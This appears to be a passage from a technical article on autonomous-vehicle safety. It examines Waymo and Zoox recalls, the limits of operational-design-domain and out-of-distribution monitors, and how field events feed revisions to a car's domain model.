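In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had entered construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, for closed freeway lanes, without a remedy ready. It is unclear from the public record whether the earlier fix failed or the cars met a different kind of closure. If Waymo's domain model had a single value for "construction zone", that value was probably too coarse, because a signed ramp closure and a gap between cones pose different problems.

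Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of the closed lanes and because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on 6 November.

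This is a case of occlusion in a deployed system. A domain model that listed whether an officer was present, but not whether the car could see the officer throughout, would be missing a dimension. The remedy could be a better classifier, or the planner could remember the officer's last instruction while the officer is out of sight.

### Failures in prediction and planning

A car can recognise everything relevant and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had programmed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, some cars drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus.

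None of the five defects fits this case well. The model presumably included school buses, since the cars stopped for them. Nothing on the road had changed. In ISO's terms, a software release had turned a scenario that was not hazardous into a hazardous one that nobody knew about. Repeating the old school-bus tests on the new release might have exposed the problem, provided they ran long enough for the car to set off again, but adding more kinds of bus to the model would not have exposed it.

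Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) also describes a fault in the response to a hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This interim remedy narrowed the ODD and left the response to flood water to be fixed in a later update.

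### Monitors that check listed conditions

A runtime monitor can warn the system during a drive, before an accident reveals the problem. An ODD monitor measures the conditions that the designers have listed and reports when any is out of bounds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses the example of a car that parks itself. The developers trace hazards to measurable conditions and give each condition numerical ranges. For instance, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and the worst fog class means visibility below 60 metres. During the drive, a Bayesian network combines the current measurements with evidence about the data and the neural network to calculate how confident the system can be in its object detector.

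Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the bounds with decision trees trained on simulated drives. The results need checking, because one pair of rules for fast driving in heavy rain counts visibility below about 2.6 kilometres as inside the ODD and better visibility as outside it. That may be an accident of the simulated data, or the simulator may have measured fog on a different scale.

An ODD monitor cannot react to a dimension missing from its list. The parking system's table of bounds covers lighting, rain, fog, snow and the car's speed, and all of these can be within bounds while a child stands half hidden behind a van.

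The Tempe crash, for example, happened within the conditions for Uber's tests there. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, lists those conditions as mapped routes on urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, any lighting, and most weather except heavy rain and snow. On the night of the crash, the car was on a mapped route at no more than 45 mph, and the road was dry and lit. Even a perfect monitor of those conditions would have detected no violation, but a monitor that counted how often an object changed class would have registered several changes in the first three seconds.

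Monitors also make mistakes about listed conditions. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise 232 ODD concepts, such as road markings, weather and hard-to-read signs, without special training. They collected ten images for each concept and measured recall, the share of images in which the model named the right concept.

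| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, coarser street categories | Precision, coarser street categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 97.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 92.2% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91.4% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 93.7% | 46% |

The last two columns come from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with fewer, more common categories. Precision is the share of a model's reports that were correct, so even GPT-4o was wrong in 18 per cent of its reports. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm can make a car stop or hand over control unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

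The best model missed 27 per cent of the 232 concepts, although the researchers had chosen images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. They consider the model too unreliable for use on board but good enough for checking routes in advance, with people reviewing the results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A team can add a concept to such a monitor just by describing it in words. But Ünal and colleagues restricted the models to a fixed list of terms to keep the output consistent, so even a model that could describe a half-hidden child could only use terms from that list.

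### Monitors that compare inputs with the training data

An out-of-distribution detector does not need a list of conditions. It measures how much an input differs from the training data, for instance by the distance between the new image's embedding and the nearest training embeddings, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. It may flag an image containing smoke or a person in a wheelchair even if nobody anticipated them, as long as they change the embedding enough.

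The threshold is a compromise, and researchers often set it so that 95 per cent of ordinary images pass. The other 5 per cent cause false alarms, which at ten images per second means one every two seconds on average. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then react later to a real problem.

The detector also measures how much an image differs from the training data, not how dangerous the situation is. A newly painted tram or an advertising balloon may differ greatly without affecting how well the car recognises pedestrians. An image of a half-hidden child may differ very little, because the training data contain thousands of parked vans and the visible half of the child changes only a small part of the image. The pedestrian detector can miss her even if its training data include similar images, since a network does not learn every example equally well.

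Suppose the alarm goes off in 5 per cent of ordinary encounters and in 10 per cent of those with a half-hidden child. If 200 of 10,000 encounters involve a half-hidden child, it goes off 510 times, but only 20 of those alarms concern these children, and the other 180 cases raise no alarm. Somebody reviewing the alarms would see a half-hidden child in about one in 26 recordings, compared with one in 50 if they chose recordings at random. This is a modest improvement. Reviewing the pedestrian detector's misses would be much more useful, because nearly half of them involved half-hidden children in the earlier example. After release, however, nobody labels every image, so most misses go unnoticed unless another sensor contradicts the camera.

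A novelty detector might not have helped with the school buses either. The fault was in what the software inferred from the scene, and the scene itself could have looked just like the training data.

### From a field event to a revised model

ISO 21448's clause on the operation phase requires developers to set up a field monitoring process before release. During operation, they look for hazards, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that the earlier analysis missed, and for changes in the environment that undermine its assumptions. They assess the risk of each finding and decide how to respond, for instance by updating the system or restricting its use.

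The process starts with recording unusual events. Uber's operators could tag them on a tablet, but a driverless car needs automatic triggers, such as hard braking, a request for remote help or conflicting camera and radar data. The car should save the raw sensor data from the preceding seconds as well as the list of detected objects, because the list will not include anything the detector missed, such as a child.

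Engineers then have to find out which part of the system failed. They could replay the recording with the van removed. If the detector then detects the child, occlusion is a good candidate for a new dimension in the classifier's domain model. If it had already detected her in the original recording and the car drove on anyway, changing that model would not solve the problem.

The school-bus filing shows how long this can take. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025. In October, its engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. By 17 November, eight weeks after that first known event, all affected cars had the fix.

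When the team revises the model, it must decide how broadly to define the new condition. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA cited seven collisions and Waymo reported nine more, spread over two years. Waymo does not separate failures to detect the barriers from wrong responses to them. A modeller who added only "chain" after the first collision would have left out gates. "Thin barrier across the lane" would cover both, and would be better than "obstacle", which is too broad to ensure that anyone tests chains or gates.

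The team then searches old recordings for the new condition to learn how common it is and whether it caused earlier misses that nobody noticed. A vision-language model with a recall of 73 per cent would find about 146 of 200 half-hidden children in an archive, so the team would have to allow for the 54 it missed when estimating how common the condition is.

Finally, the team retests the system on the new condition and all the old ones. A fix for one cause may leave others in place. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus update worked, because most of the incidents happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. These later failures may have a different cause from the one Waymo found.

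When a condition is rare, a period without further events is weak evidence that a fix worked. Zoox's recalled software had been in use for 58 days when the car drove into the smoke. If such events happened once every 58 days on average, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next 58 days even if the update had no effect. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only after about six months, so Zoox also needs tests with staged or simulated smoke.

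### What fleets do not record

Most failures have no visible consequences. If the detector misses a child who stays on the pavement, the car drives past and nobody reports anything. If only one miss in 500 led to hard braking or a collision, three reported events would correspond to about 1,500 misses. Outsiders see even fewer failures than the operator does. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry in October 2025 after a media report of a single incident, but Waymo's own monitoring had already detected an event in September.

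A fleet also collects data only from the places and times in which it drives. A hundred robotaxis in a few warm cities will record almost no snow, however many kilometres they cover. Restricting where the cars drive narrows the data further. Since Waymo began keeping its cars away from roads at risk of flooding, they have had fewer chances to record flood water, although the company had not yet developed a final remedy when it filed the recall.

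Events can also cluster. Twelve of Waymo's 13 listed entries into construction zones happened on two days, with five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Several cars may have encountered the same closure, in which case the 13 entries represent only a few road layouts.

Roads change after the model is finished, too. Construction crews can close a ramp that was open the day before, and a city can allow electric scooters on its streets. Conditions that were rare at release may become common, so a team has to update its assumed frequencies, Good–Turing estimate and failure-rate bounds instead of carrying them over to the next year or a new city. Companies also change the conditions their cars face when they expand service. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered only cars capable of driverless freeway operation, and a model adequate for city streets might not have included a closed freeway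 ramp.
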